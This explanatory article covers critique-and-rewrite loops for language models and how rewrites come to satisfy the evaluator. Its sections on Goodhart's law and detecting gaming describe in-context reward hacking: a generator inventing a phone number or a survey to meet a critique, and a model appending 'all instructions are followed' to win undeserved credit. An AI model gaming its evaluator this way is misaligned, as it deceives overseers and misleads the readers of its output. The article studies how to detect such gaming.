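# Critique-and-rewrite loops for language models, and how rewrites come to satisfy the evaluator instead of its purpose

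## How a critique-and-rewrite loop works

A critique-and-rewrite loop is a way to improve the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One call to the model drafts a text, a program or a design. A second call judges the draft and explains what is wrong with it. A further call rewrites the draft with that criticism in its prompt, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes a test or the loop reaches its limit on attempts. Developers use such loops for code, documentation, translation and customer emails. The loop does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore classes the method as test-time scaling, which means using more computing on each answer instead of on more training.

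Only the judge's score guides the loop, so rewriting produces better work if the score tracks quality. Otherwise, it produces work that scores well without necessarily being better, and the score can't distinguish the two outcomes.

### The parts and the procedure

The *generator* is the model call that writes the first draft and every rewrite. The *evaluator*, which many papers call a "critic" or "judge", assesses each draft. It is usually a model call too, but it can be a program or a person. The evaluator uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and returns scores and a *critique*, a written explanation of what is wrong and how to fix it. A *round* is one evaluation and the rewrite that follows it. The *publish gate* is the rule for deciding whether a draft is good enough to release, such as a minimum score on every criterion. The *round limit* stops the loop after a set number of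 rounds, whatever the score.

```
1  draft = generator(brief)
2  rounds = 0
3  scores, critique = evaluator(brief, rubric, draft)
4  if scores pass the gate: release draft, stop
5  if rounds = round limit: apply the round-limit rule, stop
6  draft = generator(brief, draft, critique)
7  rounds = rounds + 1, go to line 3
```

Every draft in this loop is evaluated, including the last, so a loop that uses all *R* rewrites makes 2(*R* + 1) model calls. The documentation for fast-agent, a framework for building such systems, gives the same count of eight calls for three rewrites, compared with one for a plain answer. Computation can grow faster than the number of calls because many loops include all earlier drafts in the prompt.

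Suppose a water company has to warn residents that their water will be shut off. The brief contains the facts: the water will be off in Mill Street on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm while engineers replace a valve, the taps may run brown afterwards, and if they do, residents should let them run until the water clears. The rubric has three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and a draft must score at least 4 on each to pass the gate.

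| Draft | Accuracy | Completeness | Plain wording | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Please be advised that essential maintenance will shortly affect the water supply in your area." | 5 | 2 | 2 | Give the street, the day and the hours. Cut "please be advised". |
| 2. "We will turn off the water in Mill Street on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm to replace a valve." | 5 | 3 | 5 | Warn readers about the brown water and tell them what to do about it. |
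| 3. Draft 2, followed by: "Your taps may run brown afterwards. Let them run until the water clears." | 5 | 4 | 5 | A phone number for questions would help. |

The first two drafts fail on completeness and go back for rewriting. The third passes, and the company can send it out. In this case the scores rose because the notice got better, since a resident can plan around draft 3 but not draft 1. The evaluator still had a suggestion when the loop stopped, which is normal because a model instructed to find improvements will usually find one.

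### Where the pattern comes from

In December 2022, Anthropic published an early version of the loop in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a harmless model without paying people to label harmful answers. They gave the model prompts designed to provoke a harmful answer, then appended an instruction to identify how the answer was harmful. After the model wrote this critique, they appended an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harm. In their worked example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app for doing so, then identifies an invasion of privacy in its own reply, then advises against the idea. Each pass used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and each prompt went through four passes.

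That loop did not check whether each revision was fit to release, because the revisions became training data for another model. Bai and colleagues did score the drafts, using models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. When the researchers read the texts themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later improvements were less obvious, even though the harmlessness scores kept rising. The researchers also warned that high scores from such models are less trustworthy than low ones.

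*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used the loop to produce finished answers. A single model wrote, criticised and rewrote each answer, with a separate prompt for each job and at most four rounds. A loop in which the same model writes and criticises is called self-refinement. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the refined outputs beat one-step answers by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. With GPT-4, refined replies in a dialogue task won 74.6% of comparisons with unrefined ones. On a task that required a sentence to include up to 30 given concepts, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

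Results in mathematics probably stayed flat because a wrong step in a calculation is harder to spot than a missing word. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics problems. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined cases where the loop had failed to improve a draft. They attributed 61% of them to critiques that proposed an unsuitable fix, 33% to critiques that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% to rewrites that misapplied good advice. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The finding that the evaluator was the weak part is more durable, because a generator is unlikely to fix an error that the evaluator has missed.

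The name "evaluator-optimizer" dates from December 2024, when Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* listed the loop among a handful of common designs. The guide gives two conditions for using it: a model's answers should improve demonstrably when a human puts feedback into words, and a model should be able to give that kind of feedback. A developer can test the first condition by hand in an afternoon. Both conditions concern the critique, but a model that gives useful advice on a weak draft might still be a poor judge of when the draft is finished. For that judgment, the guide offers only the more general advice to have clear criteria.

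Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the code that accompanied the guide, has no round limit. Its loop runs until the evaluator returns "PASS", which the prompt reserves for work that meets all criteria and leaves the evaluator with no further suggestions. The sample task is to write a stack, a simple data structure, that can also report its smallest element, with every operation taking constant time. The first draft did this, and the evaluator called its core algorithm correct and efficient, but it withheld the pass and listed missing error handling, type hints and documentation. The second draft is more than twice as long and arguably more robust. However, it rejects any value that is not a whole number, a restriction that was not in the task, so it would not work for a user who wanted to store decimals. The printed run ends before the evaluator gives a second verdict.

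Later guidance adds stopping rules. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes a loop that ends at a quality threshold or a maximum number of iterations, and advises developers to set both before they start. It warns that without these limits, the evaluator can keep finding minor faults and the generator can keep tweaking well after quality has levelled off. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* calls the same design a "maker-checker loop" and similarly warns of endless conversations between agents.

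There is no agreed number of rounds. fast-agent defaults to three rewrites, and its documentation recommends three to five. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, claim that production systems settle after one or two critiques, but they give no data.

### Choosing the evaluator

The simplest arrangement uses one model in both roles, and Anthropic's sample code does this by sending two different prompts through the same function. But if a model gets a date wrong because it has the wrong date in its training, it will probably approve that date when it reviews the draft. fast-agent's example instead pairs a small, cheap generator with a different model as evaluator. However, an engineer at Anthropic who built whole applications with such a loop in 2026 found that a separate evaluator was still lenient, though easier to tune towards strictness. A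 smaller step is to keep the same model but start a new conversation for the review. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends a reviewer with fresh context because the first agent's reasoning cannot influence it.

The generator also needs some minimum ability. When Madaan and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, it often repeated its old output even after receiving correct feedback.

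For some criteria a program can replace the model. DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the manual page for two components of a programming framework for language models, shows both kinds side by side. One evaluator is a line of code that counts words and gives full marks to a one-word answer. Another is a model call that judges whether a statement is factually accurate. Anthropic's 2026 guidance favours deterministic tools wherever they exist, such as the linters that check programming style. A program gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it measures exactly what its author wrote down. DSPy's example for summaries computes

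score = max(0, 1 − |*w* − 75| / 125),

where *w* is the number of words, and sets the threshold at 0.9. Any summary of 63 to 87 words therefore passes, including one that summarises a different article.

Huang and Zhou distinguish two designs by their exit test. They call a system a "loop" only if it repeats until an external check passes, such as a set of software tests. If it stops based on a model's opinion of quality, they call it a short chain. The distinction is useful even for people who call both designs loops, because a failed software test, unlike a score of 3 for "style", reveals a definite fact about a program.

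### What each side sees

In Self-Refine, the evaluator receives the task and the current draft, while the generator receives all earlier drafts and critiques so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. Anthropic's sample code shows the generator all previous attempts but only the newest feedback. Constitutional AI replaces the original answer with the revised one, which the next pass treats like a first draft. Passing along less history keeps prompts small, but a later round may bring back a fault that an earlier round removed.

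An evaluator without memory judges each draft as a new reader would, which seems the right default for work meant for new readers. An evaluator with memory can check whether the generator acted on the last critique. fast-agent's sample rubric for job application letters makes that check a separate criterion, alongside clarity and tone. When a rubric awards points for following the critique, a rewrite that follows bad advice can score higher than one that ignores it.

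Developers must also decide how much the generator learns about the scoring. DSPy's *Refine* component reveals the most. When an attempt fails, it has a model read the scoring function's source code and write hints for the next attempt. This is efficient and harmless for a one-word answer, but with the summary scorer above, the model would learn from the code that only length counts.

### Scores, critiques and thresholds

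Most systems produce both a score or verdict, which the gate uses to accept or reject a draft, and written feedback, which the generator uses to revise it. It is not entirely clear how much the written feedback contributes. Madaan and colleagues compared their usual feedback, which had to name concrete phrases and propose a concrete action, with generic advice such as "improve the efficiency of the code" and with no feedback.

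| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific critiques gave the best results in every comparison, but for code they beat no feedback by less than three points. Bai and colleagues ran a similar comparison by asking for revisions without a critique first. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones. They also found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Some of the improvement that seems to come from criticism may come from making a second attempt with the instructions in view.

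A system can also drop the critique and keep only the score. DSPy's *BestOfN* component, for example, generates several independent answers and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. Madaan and colleagues tested their loop against a similar approach by comparing one refined output with four unrefined samples from ChatGPT. Human raters preferred the refined output to all four. This is decent evidence that rewriting adds something beyond extra tries, at least for the tasks and models they used.

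With several criteria, the gate can apply one threshold to an overall rating or a hard minimum to each score. The second draft of the water notice scored 5, 3 and 5, an average of 4.3, so a gate that required an average of 4 would have released it with no warning about brown water. Averaging lets a loop pass a draft by improving whichever score is easiest to raise. Criteria do conflict in practice, as the falling helpfulness scores in Constitutional AI suggest, and Madaan and colleagues saw acronyms improve on one aspect while getting worse on another. A hard minimum prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. However, a single harsh or mistaken score can then block a good draft, and each added criterion makes that more likely.

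How high the threshold is set also matters. fast-agent rates drafts as poor, fair, good or excellent, and defines "excellent" as needing no improvement. If a developer sets the threshold at "excellent", a draft passes only when the evaluator, whose job is to suggest improvements, finds none to suggest.

### When the rounds run out

If the loop reaches its limit before any draft passes, the simplest rule is to release the last draft, as Self-Refine does. This requires no stored history, but the last draft isn't always the best. The acronym results show that rewrites don't always improve a draft, and the Anthropic engineer mentioned above sometimes preferred a middle version to the final one.

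Releasing the best-scored draft protects against a bad final rewrite. fast-agent and DSPy's *BestOfN* both work this way. The system has to keep every draft and its score, but this takes little storage. A more serious problem is that the rule relies on the evaluator where it is least reliable. Among several drafts of similar quality, the highest score tends to go to the one the evaluator overrated most. Both of these rules also release drafts that the gate rejected. Unless the software that receives the draft checks whether it passed, the gate only determines when the loop stops, and the reader still gets the failed draft.

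A stricter system withholds everything that fails. This is the only automatic rule that ensures every published draft has passed. When no draft passes, the user pays for every round and receives nothing, perhaps because of one unfair score. The rule also creates a temptation to raise the round limit until something passes, which gives a bad draft more chances to get a lenient verdict. Anthropic's 2024 sample code is an extreme case, since it never returns without a "PASS".

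The last possibility is to hand the draft to a person, ideally with its scores and critiques. *Building effective agents* recommends that agents pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck, and Microsoft's guide also allows people to take part in the exchange. A person can notice that the rubric itself is at fault, which further rounds are unlikely to reveal. But people are slow and expensive, and they become less attentive over time. Huang and Zhou describe "approval fatigue" in systems that ask permission for actions, where users who get too many requests click "approve" by reflex. The same would presumably happen to an editor who received forty borderline drafts a day. Handing drafts to a person works best when the gate resolves most cases by itself, which again requires a good evaluator.

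### Goodhart's law without training

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. Anyone working towards the target will look for ways to raise the measure, and some of those ways don't improve what it was meant to measure.

In machine learning, Goodhart's law is most familiar from training. Bai and colleagues saw it in a later stage of their project, where they trained a model to earn high scores from another model. With too much training, it became overly harsh in answering harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. That training changed the model's weights. A critique-and-rewrite loop doesn't, but the law can still apply because the loop produces variants and favours those with higher scores. The critique gives the generator directions for raising the score,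 the gate holds back every draft until the score is high enough, and the prompt carries the evaluator's earlier objections from one round to the next.

The evaluator's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want from the work. *Gaming* means raising that score without improving what it was meant to measure. When this happens inside a loop of prompts and replies, with the model's weights unchanged, researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*. Neither term implies an intention to deceive. Suppose the water company raised its gate to 5 on every criterion. Draft 3 would then fail on completeness and go back to the generator with a suggestion to add a phone number. The brief doesn't contain one, so a generator that follows the critique may well invent it. An evaluator that reads the notice without the brief can't tell that the number is invented, so the notice would get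 its 5 for completeness and go out to residents with a phone number that doesn't work.

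## Telling a real improvement from a rewrite that only satisfies the evaluator

A rewrite satisfies the *letter* of a critique if it makes the suggested change, and the *intent* if it solves the problem that prompted the critique. The notice with the invented phone number satisfies only the letter, because it adds a number, as the evaluator suggested, but residents with questions still can't reach anybody. Most good rewrites satisfy both, but a sensible rewrite can solve the problem without making the suggested change.

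### One critique, four rewrites

Suppose the water company's annual report says "Complaints about shut-offs halved after we introduced text warnings", and the evaluator responds, "This claim lacks evidence." The critique is meant to let readers know how far to believe the claim. The generator can respond in at least four ways.

| Rewrite | Meets the wording | Meets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finds evidence: "Complaints fell from 212 to 104 in the year after we introduced text warnings, according to our complaints log." | Yes | Yes |
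| Weakens the claim: "Complaints seem to have fallen since we introduced text warnings, but we have not counted them." | No | Yes |
| Adds a phrase: "Studies show that text warnings halve complaints." | On the surface | No |
| Invents a study: "A survey of 40 water companies found that text warnings halve complaints." | Yes, if nobody checks | No |

Weakening the claim is a fair fix, because the sentence then claims only what the company knows. It adds no evidence, so an evaluator that looks for a source will still find none. Looking up the figures is better if the complaints log is available. A generator that hedges every sentence the evaluator questions will produce a useless report. The rewrite with the invented study is worse than the original sentence, because readers could see that the original had no source.

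Some rubrics would rank these rewrites in the wrong order. A criterion such as "supports each claim with a source" gives full marks to the invented study and none to the honest hedge. Criteria like this, which reward an answer for containing something, are common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that such criteria carried 90% of the weight. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the evaluator to verify a fact or check that something was absent.

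The evaluator may also penalize hedging regardless of the rubric. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers before the change and only 48% after it. The larger Llama-3-70B went from 95% to 92%, and the phrases did not sway human judges. These models are old and the effect shrank with size, so current evaluators may penalize a weakened claim less.

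Models also seem to follow the wording of a critique more closely than people do. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's edits with those scientists made in response to the same reviewer comments. Two experts judged that 94% of GPT-4's edits did exactly what the reviewer had requested, against 68% of the scientists' edits. GPT-4 also reused the comment's own wording in 48% of cases, against 4% for the scientists. The comparison is limited because the experts knew which edits came from GPT-4, and because GPT-4 is now an old model. It still shows why compliance is a poor measure of quality, since some of the scientists' edits explained why the reviewer was mistaken, which can be the right response to a bad critique.

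### What people can mistake for gaming

Noise, rather than gaming, may explain why a score rises without a matching rise in quality. An evaluator may give the same draft a 3 and then a 4. The loop rewrites only the drafts that failed, and some of those failed because of an unlucky score. Their next score will tend to be higher, which looks like progress even if the rewrite changes nothing that matters. If the gain came from noise, it should shrink when the evaluator scores the final draft again, whereas a gamed draft will usually keep its high score.

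Another explanation is that the evaluator was lenient from the start. In *Autorubric*, a toolkit for scoring text with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash assess 100 chatbot replies that already had reference labels. By the labels, 19 users were "very satisfied", but the model gave that rating to 61. An evaluator like this will pass bad first drafts even when no generator has adapted them to it. If the leniency is the same for every draft, it cancels out in a comparison of the first and last drafts, whereas gaming widens the gap between the evaluator and a more reliable judgement as rewriting continues.

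Mahmoud and colleagues measured that growth while training a model to score well on rubrics. The same measure would work on successive drafts in a loop. At regular checkpoints they listed the criteria that the evaluator had newly credited since the previous one, and asked a panel of three stronger models whether it was right:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

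The rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator's ordinary errors can produce a steady rate, but a rising rate suggests that the model is learning to exploit those errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another training study, reports a similar divergence, in which an independent quality score peaked and then fell while the rubric score kept rising.

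The remaining explanation is that the rubric never stated the intent. If the water company's rubric doesn't mention length, the evaluator is right to pass a notice that grows to two pages. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even with their stronger evaluator. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it judged medical answers by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but almost 3 points lower for conciseness and nearly 1 point lower for factual correctness.

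They count this as reward hacking because the score rises while quality falls, and the harm to the reader is the same. It is still useful to treat it separately because a more accurate evaluator won't fix it; somebody has to write the missing criterion.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways pursuing a proxy can break its link with the goal. They call the goal *G* and the metric *M*, and start with a rule that accepts anything whose *M* is at least a threshold *c*. A publish gate is a rule of this kind.

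In **regressional Goodhart**, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If a loop keeps the highest-scoring of ten drafts, that draft's score will usually overstate its quality. If chance accounts for half the variance in scores, and quality and chance both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that it is the easiest kind to handle, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

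In an **extremal** failure, the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Each added practical detail may improve the first draft of a shut-off notice. But after eight rounds of requests for detail, the notice includes the valve's diameter and the contractor's name, and residents overlook the time of the shut-off. The developer may have checked the evaluator carefully, but only on ordinary drafts.

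In the **causal** case, the metric and the goal are correlated for a reason that the rewrite doesn't change. Careful writers tend to cite sources and get their facts right, so citations are a sign of accuracy. Adding "studies show" to a careless draft adds that sign without making the draft more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers are often long, so an evaluator may favour long answers, and a generator can then raise its score by padding.

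In the **adversarial** case, an agent exploits the metric because its goals differ from those of the person who chose it. In a loop, a draft could contain text aimed at the evaluator, such as a closing note that all comments have been addressed. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that in early training runs a model added statements like "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which earned it undeserved credit. The researchers added a criterion against such artefacts and report that the problem went away.

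A prompt that tells the generator to reach a score of 5 creates an incentive similar to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, where the person in charge creates a conflicting goal by offering a reward. The name comes from a story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The categories overlap. The invented study is causal because it adds a sign of care without making the draft more careful, and it is also adversarial because it deceives the evaluator. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for loops, since choosing the draft with the highest of several noisy scores still tends to give a better draft than choosing at random.

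In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the metric and the goal disagree by an extreme amount. An evaluator that is usually accurate but gives full marks to a fabricated study could leave the last draft worse than the first, whereas one that is always off by half a point mostly wastes rounds. The proof concerns optimisation that continues without limit, so it gives no figure for the harm done in a loop of three rounds.

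### Testing whether a gain is real

The easiest test is to send the unedited drafts back to the evaluator. Any rise in their scores shows how large a gain noise and selection can produce without rewriting. In *Review Arcade*, a study of AI reviews of research papers, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four models review each unedited paper three times with the same prompt to see how consistent the reviews were. Re-scoring can't detect gaming, because it doesn't test whether the rewritten draft deserves its score.

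A second option is to give the final draft to *the same evaluator without the loop's history*. If it sees only the brief, the rubric and the draft, it can't give credit for obeying earlier critiques. But it still has the same preferences and gaps in its knowledge, so if it couldn't tell before that a study was invented, it won't be able to now.

A *held-out evaluator*, which gave no feedback during the loop, can catch faults that are peculiar to one model. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models from different companies for this reason, but they concede that the panel may share weaknesses with the evaluators it was checking. Their error analysis makes this a serious worry. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, merely implied the required statement,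 or addressed the right topic without making the right point. A rewrite that exploits one of these errors may well earn undeserved credit from a held-out evaluator too. A held-out evaluator that uses the same rubric also inherits its omissions, so it should judge overall quality without the rubric as well.

*Blind human rating* comes closest to asking the readers. Raters score drafts without knowing which came first or how the evaluator judged them. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), for example, collected human essay scores separately from the loop's own. Blinding isn't always possible. D'Arcy and colleagues decided against it because GPT-4's style made its edits recognizable. Raters also disagree. In the data that Hatzel and colleagues used, different reviewers' overall scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264, where 1 would be perfect agreement.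 A few raters scoring a few drafts therefore provide little evidence, and raters who don't look up references will miss an invented study.

*A checkable outcome* does not depend on opinion, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. Examples are whether a program passes tests that the generator never saw, whether a phone number connects, and whether a cited study exists. Such checks miss some aspects of quality. A cited study may exist but not support the claim, and a notice with every fact right may still be hard to read.

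Researchers can also *classify the edits*. Hatzel and colleagues separate changes that keep a paper's content, such as clarifying a passage, from changes that invent evidence or fabricate better results. This classification would flag the invented survey in the water company's report, whatever score the report received. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), two annotators went through revised papers complaint by complaint and judged whether each problem had improved. Setting aside complaints that rewording could not fix, such as requests for new experiments, 81 of the remaining 174 showed improvement.

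Labels describe what changed, and a revision can resolve every listed complaint while making the paper worse elsewhere. The labels also depend on who assigns them. Hatzel and colleagues used the same model to review the papers, edit them and check that each edit was of a permitted type, so the check could have missed a fabrication that looked like a clarification.

All these tests have to infer gaming from indirect evidence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in an evaluator and studies how they trigger gaming during training. Knowing the bias in advance makes gaming much easier to recognise, but planted biases may be cruder than those in real evaluators.

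### When one model supplies both the feedback and the final score

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran a small improvement loop that illustrates how little a higher score can establish by itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers from written instructions. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, and the loop used the failed criteria as feedback to rewrite the instructions instead of the individual reviews. In the main experiment, Gemini-3-Flash both rewrote the instructions and graded the new reviews.

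One revision of the instructions raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for an expert's instructions. Either the reviews got much better, or the new instructions led Llama to write what Gemini-3-Flash scores highly. To check, the researchers generated new reviews and had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them.

| Instructions | Gemini-3-Flash as grader | GPT-5.4-mini as grader |
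|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised by Gemini-3-Flash | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Prepared by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain shrinks from 0.38 to 0.16, and the revised instructions now score below the expert's. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the missing 0.22 can't be attributed to satisfying Gemini-3-Flash, because the two columns differ in the reviews as well as in the grader. Having both models grade the same reviews would have avoided this problem.

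They tried a second check, in which GPT-5.4 revised the instructions and Gemini-3-Flash remained the grader. The score was 0.86, similar to the earlier score. They concede that this doesn't rule out Gemini-3-Flash favouring its own instructions, because each version of the experiment generated its own feedback and reviews. They also concede that the margins of error for the revised and expert instructions overlap under both graders, and that they never tried a different rubric.

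The improvement over the one-line instructions is probably real, since both graders found a large one and a single vague line is easy to improve on. The experiment doesn't show that the loop matched the expert. The average also hides two problems that would matter to anyone using the reviews. The share of reviews that passed the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50%, and Llama still made up details in 40–60% of its reviews, despite instructions to check the source.

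In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise and rewrite answers, using examples written by GPT-5. GPT-5 then judged 73% of the model's rewrites to be improvements. Two other models had checked the scores in the training examples, but only GPT-5 judged the rewrites. It might rate them highly because the model learned to rewrite from GPT-5's own examples. Scoring the same pairs of answers with a held-out evaluator would help show how much of the 73% remains when GPT-5 isn't the judge.

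## What probability theory predicts for repeated rounds and an imperfect gate

A loop can publish bad work even if no rewrite exploits the evaluator. The evaluator may eventually pass a bad draft by mistake, or it may give the highest score to a draft it has overrated. A developer can use elementary probability to estimate the size of both effects before building anything.

### Passing by repetition

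Let *f* be the false pass rate, the chance that the evaluator passes a bad draft in a single evaluation. The evaluator then rejects the draft with probability 1 − *f*. Suppose the rewrites leave the draft's faults in place and the evaluator's errors are independent, so that one verdict has no bearing on the next. The chance of *k* rejections in a row is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, and the chance that the draft passes at some point within *k* evaluations is

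1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With a false pass rate of 20%, a bad draft that never improves has a 36% chance of passing within two evaluations, 59% within four and 89% within ten. When *f* is small, the chance of passing within *k* evaluations is close to *k* times *f*, so four evaluations roughly quadruple the risk. A developer who wants at most 10% of unimproved bad drafts to pass within four evaluations needs a false pass rate of about 2.6% or lower.

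### A thousand drafts

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 first drafts, 600 good and 400 bad. The evaluator passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, and the system withholds any draft that never passes. After one evaluation, the system publishes 540 good drafts and 80 bad ones, so 12.9% of what it publishes (80 of 620) is bad.

Now suppose the system sends rejected drafts back for rewriting, with up to four evaluations in all, and the rewrites change nothing that matters.

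| Evaluation | Good drafts passed | Bad drafts passed | Bad share of all published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 80 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 54 | 64 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 51 | 24.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 41 | 28.2% |

The evaluator is as accurate in the fourth evaluation as in the first, but the mix of drafts changes. Most good drafts pass the first evaluation, so 84% of those sent back are bad, and from the second evaluation onwards more bad drafts pass than good ones. The three extra rounds add 60 good drafts and 156 bad ones. With unlimited rounds, every draft would eventually pass, and the bad share would reach 40%, the same as with no gate.

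Suppose each rewrite turns 30% of the rejected bad drafts into good ones and never spoils a good one. After the first evaluation, 60 good drafts and 320 bad ones remain in the loop. Rewriting repairs 96 of the bad ones, so 156 good drafts and 224 bad ones go into the second evaluation, which again passes 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. The decimals below are averages over many such batches.

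| Evaluation | Good drafts going in | Bad drafts going in | Good drafts passed | Bad drafts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 540 | 80 |
| 2 | 156 | 224 | 140.4 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 125.4 | 62.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 70.2 | 33.3 | 14.0 |

The system now publishes 776 good drafts and 164 bad ones, so 17.4% of its output is bad. That is a larger share than after a single evaluation, but the number of good drafts has also risen from 540. The extra rounds add 236 good drafts and 84 bad ones. Ignoring the cost of the model calls, they are worthwhile if a bad draft does less than 2.8 times as much harm as a good draft does good.

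Finally, suppose the rewrites also become tailored to the evaluator, so that the false pass rate climbs from 20% to 30%, 40% and 50% over the four evaluations. The gate then passes 80, 67, 44 and 23 bad drafts, for a total of 214, and 760 good ones. The bad share is 22.0%, and a draft that passes in the fourth evaluation is as likely to be bad as good. The developer might mistake the higher pass rate for success, because the system now publishes 974 drafts instead of 940, but all of the increase consists of bad drafts.

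### When the evaluator repeats its errors

These calculations assume that the evaluator's errors are independent from round to round. At the other extreme, the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same faults, so a bad draft that fails once keeps failing until a rewrite repairs it. If the rewrites repair nothing, the system publishes 540 good drafts and 80 bad ones however many rounds it runs, and the bad share stays at 12.9%. If they repair 30% of bad drafts each time, the good total rises to 729 while the bad total stays at 80, so the bad share falls to 9.9%. However, good drafts that the evaluator has wrongly rejected are never published.

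Repeated errors are therefore safer than independent ones in a loop that retries until something passes, but a gate that requires two passes on the same draft benefits from independent errors. If errors are independent, this gate accepts 4% of bad drafts and 81% of good ones, and the bad share of accepted drafts drops to 3.2%. If errors repeat, the second evaluation gives the same result as the first and doesn't reduce that share.

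*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models the cases in between by giving each draft its own chance of passing. Suppose that 100 of the 400 bad drafts have an 80% chance of passing and the other 300 have none, so the average is still 20%. Within four evaluations, nearly all of the 100 pass and none of the 300 do. With useless rewrites and independent errors on good drafts, 14.3% of published drafts are bad, compared with 28.2% when every bad draft has the same chance. Most of the bad drafts that are likely to pass do so in the first few rounds, so extra rounds let few more through.

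Real evaluators seem to share errors. Iyengar analysed published verdicts from eight language-model evaluators on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, the evaluators accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so the 20% in the example above is not pessimistic. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight evaluators, compared with about 15% if errors were independent at the same average rate.

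A majority vote of nine calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which made a pass no more reliable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. Iyengar proves that voting makes a pass less reliable exactly when it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than correct passes. A developer can roughly check this condition on a few dozen drafts of known quality.

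### Starting again instead of rewriting

Blind resampling discards a failed draft and generates another from the same prompt, with no critique. Its mathematics is simpler. Suppose each new draft is good with probability *p*, and the evaluator passes good drafts with probability *t* and bad ones with probability *f*. A new draft is both good and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and it is accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a good published draft after at most *n* attempts is

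(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are good, which doesn't depend on *n*. The second is the chance that at least one draft passes, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Their product therefore can't exceed the first factor, however many attempts are made.

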